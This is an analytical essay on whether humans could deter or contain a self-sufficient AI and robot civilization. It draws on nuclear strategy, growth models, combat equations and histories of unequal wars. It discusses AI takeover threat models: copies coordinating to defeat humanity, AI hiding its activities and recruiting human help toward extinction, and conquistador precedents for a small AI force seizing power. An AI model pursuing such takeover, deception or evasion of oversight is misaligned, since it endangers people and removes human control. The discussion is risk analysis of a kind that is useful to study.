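# Containing a technologically superior machine civilization, and what nuclear deterrence could do against it

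## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

A machine civilization is a population of AI systems and robots that can run, repair and expand its own industry without people. None exists today, but the idea is older than present AI systems. The roboticist Hans Moravec imagined machine industry spreading into space, and Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, predicted a war among people over whether to build such machines. Films like the Terminator series made war between people and machines a familiar story. The practical question is whether people could stay safe beside a civilization that invents and builds faster than they do. Nuclear weapons are relevant because they are the most destructive weapons people have, and because both sides in the Cold War relied on them to keep the other from attacking.

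Suppose machines control a stretch of desert, with their own mines, power stations, and chip and robot factories. People control everything else, including the nuclear arsenals. The machines want to expand, and people want to keep the land, water and metal that the expansion would use up. Human governments draw a line around the desert and announce that they will fire if the machines cross it. In the first year, the machines build about as well as people do. But their industry improves faster, so each year the governments are threatening an opponent with better sensors, better interceptors and deeper tunnels. Does the threat keep the machines inside the line, and for how long? If it fails, do people at least survive?

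*The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, gives a reason to doubt that the stronger side simply wins. It separates brute force, which takes or holds something by strength, from the power to hurt, which makes the other side choose to give way. Unlike brute force, the power to hurt mostly doesn't depend on who is stronger, because one side's ability to cause pain does not shrink when the other side can cause pain too. Schelling observed that nobody doubted the Soviet Union could kill people and wreck buildings in Hawaii or Chicago, even though nobody believed it could take either place. People with a few hundred warheads might likewise have no hope of beating the machines but still be able to hurt them badly.

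Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, argues that will and determination, rather than raw power, usually decide a contest of threats. One of her cases is North Vietnam, which made victory require more sacrifice than the United States would accept. Applying this to machines also assumes that the human side's weapons still get through and that the machines care about what the weapons destroy. Nobody can test either assumption directly while no machine civilization exists. The evidence comes from theory, physics, the history of unequal conflicts between people, exercises, and measurements of present AI systems, and some of these sources are much stronger than others.

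### Self-sufficiency, the capability gap and containment

Machines are self-sufficient if they can keep power, chip production, factories and repairs going without human labour. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposed testing for this by asking whether AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

Cotra explains that just to keep running, the machines would have to maintain and eventually replace the power lines, the chips and the buildings that house the chips. To grow, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants. To keep growing, they would have to find substitutes for whatever ran short and cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry. An AI system might be able to do every one of these jobs and still fail the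 test because people had kept one of them, such as building power plants, for themselves.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee agree that no present AI system comes close to doing without humans, whatever its software skills. Factories already turn out humanoid robots by the thousands or tens of thousands, but Cotra grants that the robots are not very useful yet. Lee says their hands lack the fine touch of human ones. He also doubts their durability, since a robot that goes back to the factory every week cannot replace a worker. He also points to knowledge that nobody has written down, such as what thousands of Taiwanese chip workers know about the settings of particular machines.

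Cotra and Lee disagree widely about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he allows a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Both forecasts are judgements. Lee calls his a strong intuition from years of writing about robots that arrived late, and Cotra's depends on her expectation that companies will automate physical and software work in parallel.

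Cotra and Lee both expect a stage before full self-sufficiency in which AI systems make the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces do the remaining physical jobs. Cotra thinks a few thousand people might be enough, while Lee thinks it would take tens of millions. The number matters because machines that need human workers cannot kill everyone without, as Cotra puts it, taking themselves down too, and because those workers can refuse to work. Self-sufficiency removes this leverage, leaving humans with whatever they can offer, block or destroy.

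The capability gap is the difference between what the two sides can invent, build and do in a given time. Suppose people take five years to design and field a new interceptor and the machines take a month. The machines would then go through sixty designs while people finish one, so people could start with more of everything and still fall behind. The gap is separate from self-sufficiency. A machine population could be self-sufficient but improve slowly, or be highly inventive but still depend on human electricians.

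Containment means keeping another party within limits of territory, resources or action that it could otherwise exceed. This can be done by physical restraint or by threat. Schelling illustrated the difference with jail, which succeeds at locking criminals up when many are behind bars, but succeeds at frightening them out of crime when few ever have to go there. In the desert case, physical restraint would mean stopping every robot at the line for years, even as the robots improved. A nuclear arsenal is poorly suited to that task, so if it contains the machines at all, it does so mostly through threat.

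### The vocabulary of deterrence

Cold War strategists worked out most of the terms for such threats. Deterrence by punishment prevents an attack by threatening a loss greater than the attacker's gain. US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara (1967) quantified this threat in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech, saying that 400 of the weapons America kept on alert, averaging more than a megaton each, could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

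Deterrence by denial prevents an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. McNamara (1962), in *The No-Cities Doctrine*, urged America's European allies to strengthen their non-nuclear forces so that "no aggression, small or large, can succeed" against them. In practice, denial and punishment overlapped. NATO had fewer ground troops than the Warsaw Pact, so, as Biddle notes, both its threat to defeat an invasion and its threat to punish one relied on American nuclear weapons. A capability gap weakens denial first, because denial depends on being able to defeat the attack. A side that would lose the fight can still deter by threatening punishment, provided that enough of its weapons would survive and reach their targets.

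A first strike, as the term is used here, is an attack that destroys the other side's means of retaliating. A second strike is the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written at the RAND Corporation, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that only a second-strike capability deters. A commentator had claimed that ten American bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter answered that even with the bombers at ten separate, heavily sheltered sites, the chance of one surviving would be around one in a million. By 1967 the United States had responded to this problem by spreading out and hiding its force, and McNamara could cite 41 Polaris submarines carrying 656 missile launchers, most of them under the sea at any moment.

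Surviving the attack is only one of the obstacles. Wohlstetter listed six that a retaliatory force has to clear: it must

- operate in peacetime without ruinous cost or accidents,
- survive the enemy's attack,
- make and transmit the decision to fire,
- reach enemy territory,
- get through the defences there,
- destroy the target in spite of shelters and dispersal.

Nuclear retaliation depends on several steps in sequence, so an opponent needs to block only one of them. For a side with weaker technology, this is the most worrying feature of the scheme. Sinking the submarines, jamming the orders or shooting down the warheads would each be enough, if it worked nearly every time.

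Counterforce is an attack on the enemy's weapons and command systems rather than on its cities or industry. The standard example is McNamara's speech at Ann Arbor on 9 June 1962. He proposed that in a nuclear war the United States should aim to destroy the enemy's forces and not its civilian population, an idea he soon played down, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's introduction to *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech*. A machine attack on the human arsenal would clearly be counterforce. The term is less clear for a human attack on the machines. A chip factory is industry, but it is also where the machine population comes from and where production of its next weapons begins, so the same building may count as both "forces" and "cities".

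Credibility is the other side's belief that a threat would be carried out. In the 1960s nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but Schelling reported in *The Art of Commitment* that he had heard Frenchmen doubt that the United States would launch missiles to defend France. The Western garrison in Berlin was supposed to settle such doubts. Its 7,000 American soldiers could not stop a Soviet attack, but on Schelling's account their deaths would have forced the United States to fight. However, *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) argues that small deployments like this do not deter aggression.

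All of this assumes that each side can seriously harm the other. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies theories of war to AI, and for this reason he considers only AI systems with roughly human-level power. He says that models of bargaining and threat do not apply to people stepping on an ant-hill, because the ants cannot do them significant harm. So an answer that is right for a small capability gap may be wrong for a large one, and in the desert case the gap keeps growing.

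### Where the machines are

Whether a threat of destruction makes sense also depends on where the machines are. There are three settings, and arguments that work in one often fail in another.

In the first, the machines are mixed into the human economy. Holden Karnofsky expects this by default. His Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes people creating huge numbers of AI systems because it is profitable, and giving them control over many robots and perhaps weapons. The machines would share cities and a power grid with people, so a warhead aimed at the machines would also be aimed at people. A war in this setting would look like a civil war, the kind that Goldstein notes accounts for most wars and most casualties today. Nuclear deterrence would help little. Containment would depend on whether people can oversee the systems they use, still switch them off, and keep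 the capability gap from opening.

The desert case belongs to the second setting, in which the machines hold a bounded territory on Earth. Karnofsky calls such a place an "AI headquarters", meaning property where AI systems can safely run servers and factories. He adds that once it had enough destructive power and enough human allies, people would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries now. The machines might then deter the people. Goldstein is more hopeful, suggesting that granting AI systems territory could give both parties borders to respect. Comparisons with the Cold War, the history of weaker states and the theory of bargains between rivals all fit this setting best. The boundary may not be clear, however. Karnofsky also describes machines that go underground, split up among several headquarters or hide on hardware that people think they control. To the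 extent that they do, the problem partly returns to the first setting.

In the third setting the machines hold a whole planet, which could be Earth after machines have spread over it. Cotra imagines growth that continues until the machines reach the Earth's carrying capacity for AI "life", or move out into space. On a machine-covered Earth, people would hold the bounded territory. The question then is how much damage nuclear weapons could do to an industry scattered over continents, and how much they would harm people through the air, the climate and the food supply.

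The other meaning is a separate world, such as Mars. The two sides no longer share an atmosphere, so fallout and a ruined climate on one world would not harm the other. Travel time and warning time become important, and missiles built to cross an ocean cannot reach the target. Distance alone would not bring safety. Cold Takes asks readers to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilization using only the Internet, and argues that people would be right to worry.

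The survival of the human arsenal matters wherever humans rely on it for deterrence, whether or not the two sides share a planet. The settings can also occur in sequence, with machines first working in every office, then having a headquarters, and later a planet of their own. A policy that works in one setting may only give humans more time before the next.

### Containing, defeating and surviving

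"Could people win?" runs together three aims that ask very different things of the human side.

Defeating the machines would mean destroying or disarming them so thoroughly that they could no longer resist. This has to work only once, but it has to be close to complete, because any self-sufficient remnant can grow back. Containing them means enforcing limits indefinitely against an opponent that is getting better at breaking them. The machines might also see containment as a serious loss. Cold Takes includes being "forcibly contained" in its definition of defeat for humanity, along with being killed or enslaved, and a stronger party has the same reason to object to containment.

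Surviving alongside the machines is a more modest aim than containing them. People stay alive and run their own affairs, while the machines do as they like elsewhere. This requires only that the machines would lose more than they gained by attacking people, or that they do not want to attack.

Surviving beside machines and containing them require different nuclear threats. Schelling took the national border as a rough dividing line. A threat to fight for the homeland is believable even if nobody states it, but a government has to convince others that it would fight for anything beyond the border, since many territories are not worth a war. If the machines attacked human cities, it would be easy to believe that some government would fire back. To contain the machines, a government would have to convince them that it would start a nuclear war over one more empty valley, knowing that they could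 retaliate, and then convince them again over the next one. So even before we consider technology, a nuclear arsenal looks more useful for surviving beside machines than for containing them.

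## How quickly could machines pull ahead?

A machine state in a desert would begin with a tiny share of the world's industry. It would have to grow to threaten people, and two feedback loops could make it grow fast. In the first, AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do better research. In the second, robots build more robots, along with the mines, power stations and factories that robots need. The research loop runs on computers and could complete a cycle in months. The industrial loop would take longer because it involves moving earth and pouring concrete. Until it got going, the machines might have excellent designs for interceptors but have built very few.

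### AI systems that do AI research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when this loop would speed up by itself. It focuses on algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a model of a given ability takes less computing power to train. A gain in efficiency affects later discoveries in two ways. First, new ideas build on old ones. In most industries this effect is weak, and a 1% larger stock of ideas brings well under 1% more new ideas, because the easy ones are found first. Second, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find improvements faster. If a 1% gain in efficiency raises the rate of discovery by more than 1% through both effects combined, with no extra researchers or chips, the acceleration sustains itself. If the total is below 1%, growth slows and the loop dies out.

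Whether progress accelerates can depend on how useful AI systems are to researchers, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose 1% better algorithms raise the rate of discovery by 0.4% directly, and also make AI systems 2% more capable. If each 1% of capability adds 0.2% to the rate of discovery, the second route contributes another 0.4%. The total is 0.8%, which is less than the original 1%, so the feedback loop dies out. If AI systems were twice as useful to researchers, the second route would contribute 0.8%, the total would be 1.2%, and progress would accelerate.

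On this model, AI could do every research job and progress could still slow down, if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than AI systems' ability to find them. The model therefore doesn't support the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

Experiments are one likely bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing computers meant for a thousand might spend most of their time waiting for results. Training data and the chips needed to run the AI researchers could also run short.

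AI might also improve only part of the process. If training a model has two steps that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them, it can at most halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, meaning that progress accelerates and then stalls at the part AI cannot improve. They also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI systems get rapidly better at tuning algorithms but not much better at other work. A machine civilization with that kind of lead would write excellent software but still struggle with industrial work such as copper mining.

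Two of the same researchers discuss these limits in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They don't find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds the rest of the economy, where higher output pays for more research. In a simulation with full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors, growth became infinite within six years. Nothing physical grows without limit, so the model presumably stops describing the world at about that point. The simulation also assumes that AI takes over software research completely, which is the step most in doubt.

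### Robots that build robots

The industrial loop is easier to estimate, because governments already record what factories need. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used the US government's 2017 tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the equipment each industry holds. Binder applied the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow by reinvesting its output. Binder finds that output could double roughly every year if robots and AI systems did all the work and there were no new inventions. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which also considers full automation, is broadly in line with this.

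Today's economy takes decades to double because, according to Binder, nobody gains by building factories without workers to staff them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they make, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could make their own workers, nearly all output could go into expansion, which could make a yearly doubling possible. The workers would also be cheap. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour covers its cost in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

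Several things would slow the loop. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, though on Binder's figures it stays well under two years. If half of output went to consumption, doubling would take 20 months. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would need closer to two years at today's costs. The start would be slower because the first robot factories would have to compete for scarce machine tools. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second time.

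Binder is less worried about materials. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in ore prices would slow growth only a little, and oil is the one resource he expects to run truly short. He also doesn't think growth would stop because a few jobs still needed people. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers.

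Chip plants look like a harder limit than this suggests. Binder argues that robots and chips are such a small fraction of total output that even a tenfold rise in their cost would change little. But cost may be the wrong measure. The most advanced plants depend on a few highly specialised tools with long lead times, and on the kind of unwritten knowledge that Lee attributes to Taiwanese chip workers, so doubling the budget may not double the output within a year. Machines might get around this by using older kinds of chip, which are easier to make in bulk but do worse on speed and power.

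Binder's growth rate is for an economy that already contains all 402 industries. A new machine state in the desert would start with only a handful of them, and would have to build the rest or buy their products from people. Its early growth could be fast in percentage terms but still depend on imported parts. All these estimates also assume an AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, which Binder says present systems are not close to.

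### When would the machines draw level?

If both sides grow at steady rates, the date of parity depends only on how far ahead people start and how much faster the machines grow.

time to parity = ln(initial ratio) / (machine growth rate − human growth rate)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the growth rates are continuous. Suppose people start with 100 times the machines' output and grow by 3% a year, a rate of about 0.030, while the machines double every year, a rate of ln 2, or 0.693. The difference between the rates is 0.663. Dividing ln 100, or 4.605, by 0.663 gives 6.9, so the machines catch up in about seven years. If they double every five years instead, their rate is 0.139 and they catch up in 42 years.

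| Machine output doubles every | Years to parity, people start 100 times ahead | Years to parity, people start 1,000 times ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7 | 10 |
| 20 months | 12 | 18 |
| 2 years | 15 | 22 |
| 5 years | 42 | 63 |

The doubling time matters far more than the head start. If the machines' output doubles every year, a head start ten times larger gives people only a little over three extra years. Waiting for clear signs of danger would also be a mistake. If people started with 100 times the machines' output, they would still have ten times as much halfway to parity, and more than three times as much after five years, with less than two years left. Seven years after parity the machines would produce over 100 times as much as people, and a growing lead makes any bargain between the two sides hard to keep.

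The formula assumes steady growth rates. If the machines needed four years to get their first factories going, those years would be added to the seven. The human economy could also grow faster than 3%. If people automated their own industry and doubled output every two years, the machines would take about thirteen years to reach parity instead of seven, and if people matched the machines' growth rate, the machines would never reach it. But automation would fill the human economy with the same kind of machines, and safety would then depend on controlling them.

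Equal output also doesn't guarantee equal power. Binder points out that military strength still depends on industrial capacity, and that in an economy doubling every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. But a side might win with less production if it has better designs, or hold out with less if it only wants to defend itself. The formula measures how fast industrial advantage shifts, but not how much production a side needs to win or defend itself.

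### Could machines of merely human ability win by number?

Karnofsky, writing in Cold Takes in 2022, drops the earlier assumption that the machines need some kind of edge. He supposes that each AI system is about as able as a skilled person working remotely, and argues that there could be an enormous number of them almost at once.

Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever owns the computers that trained the first human-level system can use them afterwards to run many copies. Karnofsky supposes that training takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The operations used in training would then be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or several hundred million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. They could then earn money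 to rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on the same computers. Karnofsky thinks the number of copies could quickly reach billions.

Karnofsky took the numbers from a report by Cotra and simplified them by assuming a single system, trained in one run, that arrives around 2036. They are guesses with very wide margins. If running a copy took 10^15 operations a second, Cotra's central estimate, and training took the same amount of computing power as before, there would be about 30 million copies. Karnofsky notes that using Cotra's central assumptions throughout would give a larger population than his own, because training would also take more computing power.

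A commenter discussing the Cold Takes post on the forum LessWrong questioned whether the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it would keep growing. The commenter estimated that a training budget would pay for roughly as much output as there was text in the training data. Once developers run short of new data, the number of copies would level off, and further progress would come from better copies. The machine population could still jump suddenly, but it would not keep growing indefinitely.

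Another commenter doubted that the copies would act together, because different companies would own them and use other AI systems to watch them. Karnofsky replied that this relies on methods for keeping AI systems obedient that researchers don't agree will work, and that he was asking only what AIs could do if they did aim to defeat humanity. The commenter answered that the AI systems would still need some way to trust each other, and that whatever they used would also help people watch them. If they planned by email, for example, a person could pretend to be one of them and ask about the plan. Karnofsky describes his argument fairly, but he assumes the copies would coordinate, and 300 million copies that obeyed rival owners would not be a civilization.

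The need for experiments also limits this argument. If the owner uses every training computer to run copies, none are left for the copies' own experiments. They could still write software, trade and plan, but several hundred million copies might make much slower research progress than several hundred million scientists would.

### The evidence in late 2026

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put it at three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. By May the best models had reached the top of the measurable range, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The time horizon has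 risen steeply, but it is measured mostly on software tasks, so it is weak evidence of how well machines could run mines or power stations.

The developers' own figures also show rapid change. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the company released its coding tool. Anthropic reports that the lines of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. On his software blog, Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on AI there rose from close to zero in February 2026 to about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

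Lines of code and dollars spent measure activity, not how much faster research is going. People's estimates of their own productivity gains are smaller. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and an Anthropic document with a figure of about four times. They consider the size of these gains hard to interpret but the upward trend clear.

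They also roughly estimate whether the research loop already sustains itself. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and estimate that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. On that assumption, the loop sustains itself only if those 6.5 points also multiply research productivity by 2.7, or roughly 15% per point. The gains that engineers report suggest about 9%, so the loop exists but is too weak to keep accelerating without more people and chips, although it seems to be getting stronger.

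This conclusion could easily change with better data. The estimates of yearly algorithmic progress that the paper lists range from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold. If the tenfold figure is right and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop has already crossed it. Research effort may also have grown faster than the paper assumes. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding AI grew a hundredfold in six months. If efficiency gains did not speed up to match, the threshold would be higher than 15%. The paper describes its calibration as very rough, and it cannot establish whether a runaway acceleration is near.

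There is much less sign of the industrial loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. This finding and the limited robots that Cotra and Lee describe suggest that machines could pull ahead in software years before they do in manufacturing.

### Why self-sufficiency is the threshold

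Binder's case, in which one task in twenty is left to people, shows why growth and self-sufficiency have to be judged separately. A few remaining human jobs hardly slow growth. But if one of those jobs is repairing power lines, a machine industry could be growing at almost full speed and still be unable to survive without people.

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, reached the same threshold by a different method. As Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out. They then tried to disprove it by looking at nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change. They examined only whether an AI could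 kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads in the world, the team thought some people would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter. It considered disease more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. But a combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, and the AI would then have to find the communities that had cut themselves off. To cause extinction by warming the climate, the AI would have to make a few hundred million tons of industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, without inspectors noticing.

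From these cases the team drew four requirements. The AI would have to

- adopt extinction as an objective,
- gain control of the physical systems that create the threat,
- persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough,
- keep going without people to support it.

An AI that lacked any one of these would fail. The last requirement is self-sufficiency. To kill the survivors, the AI would have to keep acting after society had begun to collapse, and it could not do that if its power supply failed along with society.

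This structured analysis of scenarios by three researchers sets a very high bar, extinction, and a machine civilization could defeat people, or kill most of them, without reaching it. The Sociable, a technology news site, summarised the study as finding that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own but could still cause considerable devastation if given the instructions, the access and the power to decide. Dependence on people therefore protects against a deliberate attack by machines that want to survive, but not against machines that miscalculate or don't care whether they survive.

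Machines may also reach the threshold before the chip industry is fully automated. In the Cold Takes discussion, one commenter argued that machines without people would need robots able to support the entire human economy. Another replied that they would not need to make everything at once, because they could run on existing chips, scrap metal and salvaged parts, even if it took them thirty years to make a new chip. The first commenter then lowered the requirement to a city-sized economy, with many thousands of humanlike robots to run power plants, drive trucks and build more robots, and thought a million would probably be enough. Whether chips would last thirty years is uncertain, but if a tenth of those still working failed each year, about a third would be left after ten years. A government watching for the first chip plant to run without human workers might therefore miss the threshold,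 since large stocks of chips and spare parts, together with enough robots to keep the power on, could let machines break with people years before such a plant existed.

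## Can a side with worse technology hold off a better one?

Early in the desert case, people would have many more soldiers and weapons than the machines, but of lower quality. Around the time of the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how numbers trade off against quality in battle. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) derives the result from two equations. Suppose H human units fight M machine units, and every unit can see and shoot at the enemy. Each human unit destroys h machine units an hour, and each machine unit destroys m human units an hour.

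human losses per hour = m × M

machine losses per hour = h × H

Both forces shrink as the battle goes on, but the quantity hH² − mM² stays the same. If it starts above zero, only the machines can be wiped out, so people win. The fighting strength of a force is therefore its quality times the square of its number, which is Lanchester's square law. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also loses a smaller share of itself to each enemy shot.

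If 100 machines are each nine times as effective as a human unit, their strength is 9 × 100², or 90,000. Three hundred human units have a strength of 300², also 90,000, so three times the number matches nine times the effectiveness. With 400 units, people would win and have about 265 left.

This only works if all the human units fight at once. If the 300 units arrived in three groups of 100, the machines would beat each group in turn and still have about 82 of their original 100. MacKay draws the usual military lesson that a side should almost never divide its forces. Humans could find this hard to follow, since their forces belong to many governments and would have to cover a long border.

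The square law also fails when soldiers can't aim. Artillery firing blindly into an area hits more if there are more targets in it, so a larger force no longer gains by spreading the enemy's fire. A force's strength then rises only in proportion to its size, and people would need nine times as many units to match machines nine times as good. Hiding and spreading out would help people by forcing the machines to fire blind, but only as long as the machines' sensors could not find them.

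MacKay describes another exception that fits the machine case well. When a few excellent units face a crowd, they find targets easily, but most of the crowd can't get into the fight. Suppose 2,000 human units face 100 machines, each 200 times as effective. Under the square law, people have twice the machines' strength and should win. In MacKay's model of the crowded battle, though, only about 13 human units would be left by the time the machines had lost half their number. The model applies only while people greatly outnumber the machines, but by the time it stopped applying, people would have lost their advantage in numbers.

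These equations fit some real battles better than others. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports that the square law fits Iwo Jima in 1945 very closely, with an R² of 0.99, where 1 would be perfect. But the linear law also reached 0.90 there, and neither law worked for the tank battle at Kursk in 1943. MacKay concludes that models of this type are of little use for predicting a particular battle. They also leave out reinforcements, as *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) points out, and in a long war with machines, factories would probably matter more than the first battle. The square law is therefore a reason to think that numbers can make up for quality, but we can't use it to work out by how much in practice.

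### The record of unequal wars

Weaker sides win wars more often than their strength would suggest. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) found that the weaker side won nearly 30% of 197 unequal wars between 1800 and 1998. An article at Nieman Watchdog, a Harvard journalism site, extends the count to 2003 and gives nearly the same share. The figure somewhat overstates how often the weak win, because Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong.

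The 30% figure also rests on a measure of strength that ignores technology. Arreguín-Toft multiplied each side's armed forces by its population, and called a war unequal if the stronger side's product was at least ten times the weaker side's. A country with a little over three times as many soldiers and people as its opponent would qualify as the stronger side. Japan counts as the weak side in its 1894–95 war with China, as does Israel in 1967, though both were at least as modern as their opponents. By this measure, people would at first be the strong side against a desert full of machines. The 30% therefore doesn't estimate how often a side with worse technology wins, and the true figure could well be lower.

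Arreguín-Toft explains the results by the strategies each side used. A direct strategy targets the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one targets the enemy's will to fight. The usual indirect strategy is guerrilla war for the weak side and, for the strong side, what he calls barbarism, meaning attacks on civilians, including bombing that continues after it no longer has a military purpose. The strong side won 76% of the time when both sides used the same kind of strategy, but the weak side won 63% of the time when they used different kinds. Wars with different kinds of strategy lasted almost five years on average, compared with under three for the rest. He thinks the delay defeats the strong side because its leaders have promised a quick victory, and support falls when they don't deliver one.

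Arreguín-Toft's figure of 63% for weak-side wins when the two sides' strategies differed rests on few cases. A reading note from the French Ministry of Defence (2013) reproduces a table from his later book with 151 wars in which the strategies matched and 22 in which they differed, so the weak side won about 14 of the 22. Some of the coding is also debatable. Arreguín-Toft lists Vietnam, his main example, as a war of matching strategies, but in a footnote to the same article he counts it as one of differing strategies.

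*Rage Against the Machines* (2009) offers a rival explanation. States routinely beat insurgents in the nineteenth century but increasingly failed to in the twentieth, which the paper attributes mostly to mechanization. Armies that travel in vehicles learn less about the people around them, so they find it harder to tell who the insurgents are.

*Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) compares what the two sides had at stake. The Algerians and the Vietnamese could not invade France or the United States, so they could not defeat the stronger power militarily, only make it give up. The war was total for them but limited for the stronger power, where it had to compete with everything else the government and voters wanted. At the peak of the ground war in Vietnam, the United States had less than a quarter of one per cent of its population there. France won the Battle of Algiers in 1957,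 partly by torture, but left Algeria within five years because the war had become too costly and divisive at home.

### Would machines give up?

A war against machines would lack most of what wore down France and the United States. Robots have no parents or voters to object to their deaths, and a factory can replace them. If people destroyed 1,000 robots a day, each costing $30,000, the machines would lose about $11 billion a year, or roughly 1% of the output of a trillion-dollar economy. They could afford that indefinitely, especially if their economy was growing.

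Part of Mack's argument might still apply. He thought limited wars cause trouble under any political system because they use up resources that someone in power wants for something else. Portugal was a dictatorship when he wrote, with no open opposition to its African wars, but its elite was split over whether they were worth fighting. In the book version of his study, Arreguín-Toft (2005) also argues that his pattern holds whatever the regime type or weapons technology. Machines might have other uses for their robots and chips, and different AI systems might disagree about the war. If overcoming human resistance in a valley took more resources than its metal was worth, the machines could decide to mine somewhere else. This would require them to have limited aims, and people would have to keep increasing their resistance as the machines came to need fewer resources to fight.

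Mack also described cases where the stronger side did not give up. White settlers in Rhodesia and South Africa fought much harder than distant colonial governments because they expected to lose everything if defeated. The Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian rising of 1956 quickly because it saw its own security at risk. Machines that needed land to keep growing might see the stakes as the settlers did. A human threat to destroy the machine civilization could also turn a limited war into a total one.

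Another weakness of guerrilla war, according to Arreguín-Toft, is that it depends on the attacker's restraint. Guerrillas leave their farms and families within the enemy's reach, and need civilians to feed and hide them. Russia defeated the Murids, Muslim fighters in the Caucasus, after it had cut down much of the forest in Chechnya and could bring up its heavy guns. Arreguín-Toft argues that such methods fail in the long run if the attacker wants political control, because they turn the population against it. Self-sufficient machines that wanted the land would not need the population to cooperate, or even to survive. The history of guerrilla war therefore offers people much less hope than the headline figure suggests, unless the machines had some reason to hold back.

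### Conquest, purchase, imitation and the bomb

The Spanish conquests are the most commonly cited examples of how badly things could go. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. In his post *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used both cases to argue against the idea that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. He argued that somewhat better technology and a good understanding of local politics might be enough, even for a small group. Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that the cases are suggestive and prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that he had since read more history and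 that his overall opinion had not changed.

One reply is that disease was the main cause of the Spanish victories. Smallpox killed huge numbers of people in Mexico during the war, and an epidemic may have set off the civil war that divided the Incas just before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo's third case, Afonso de Albuquerque, is a partial answer. Afonso usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and no help from disease, but he seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean and had largely completed his plan by 1513. However, he had more support from home than the Spaniards did, and his success shows only that a small force could control trade at a distance, whereas Cortés and Pizarro took whole empires.

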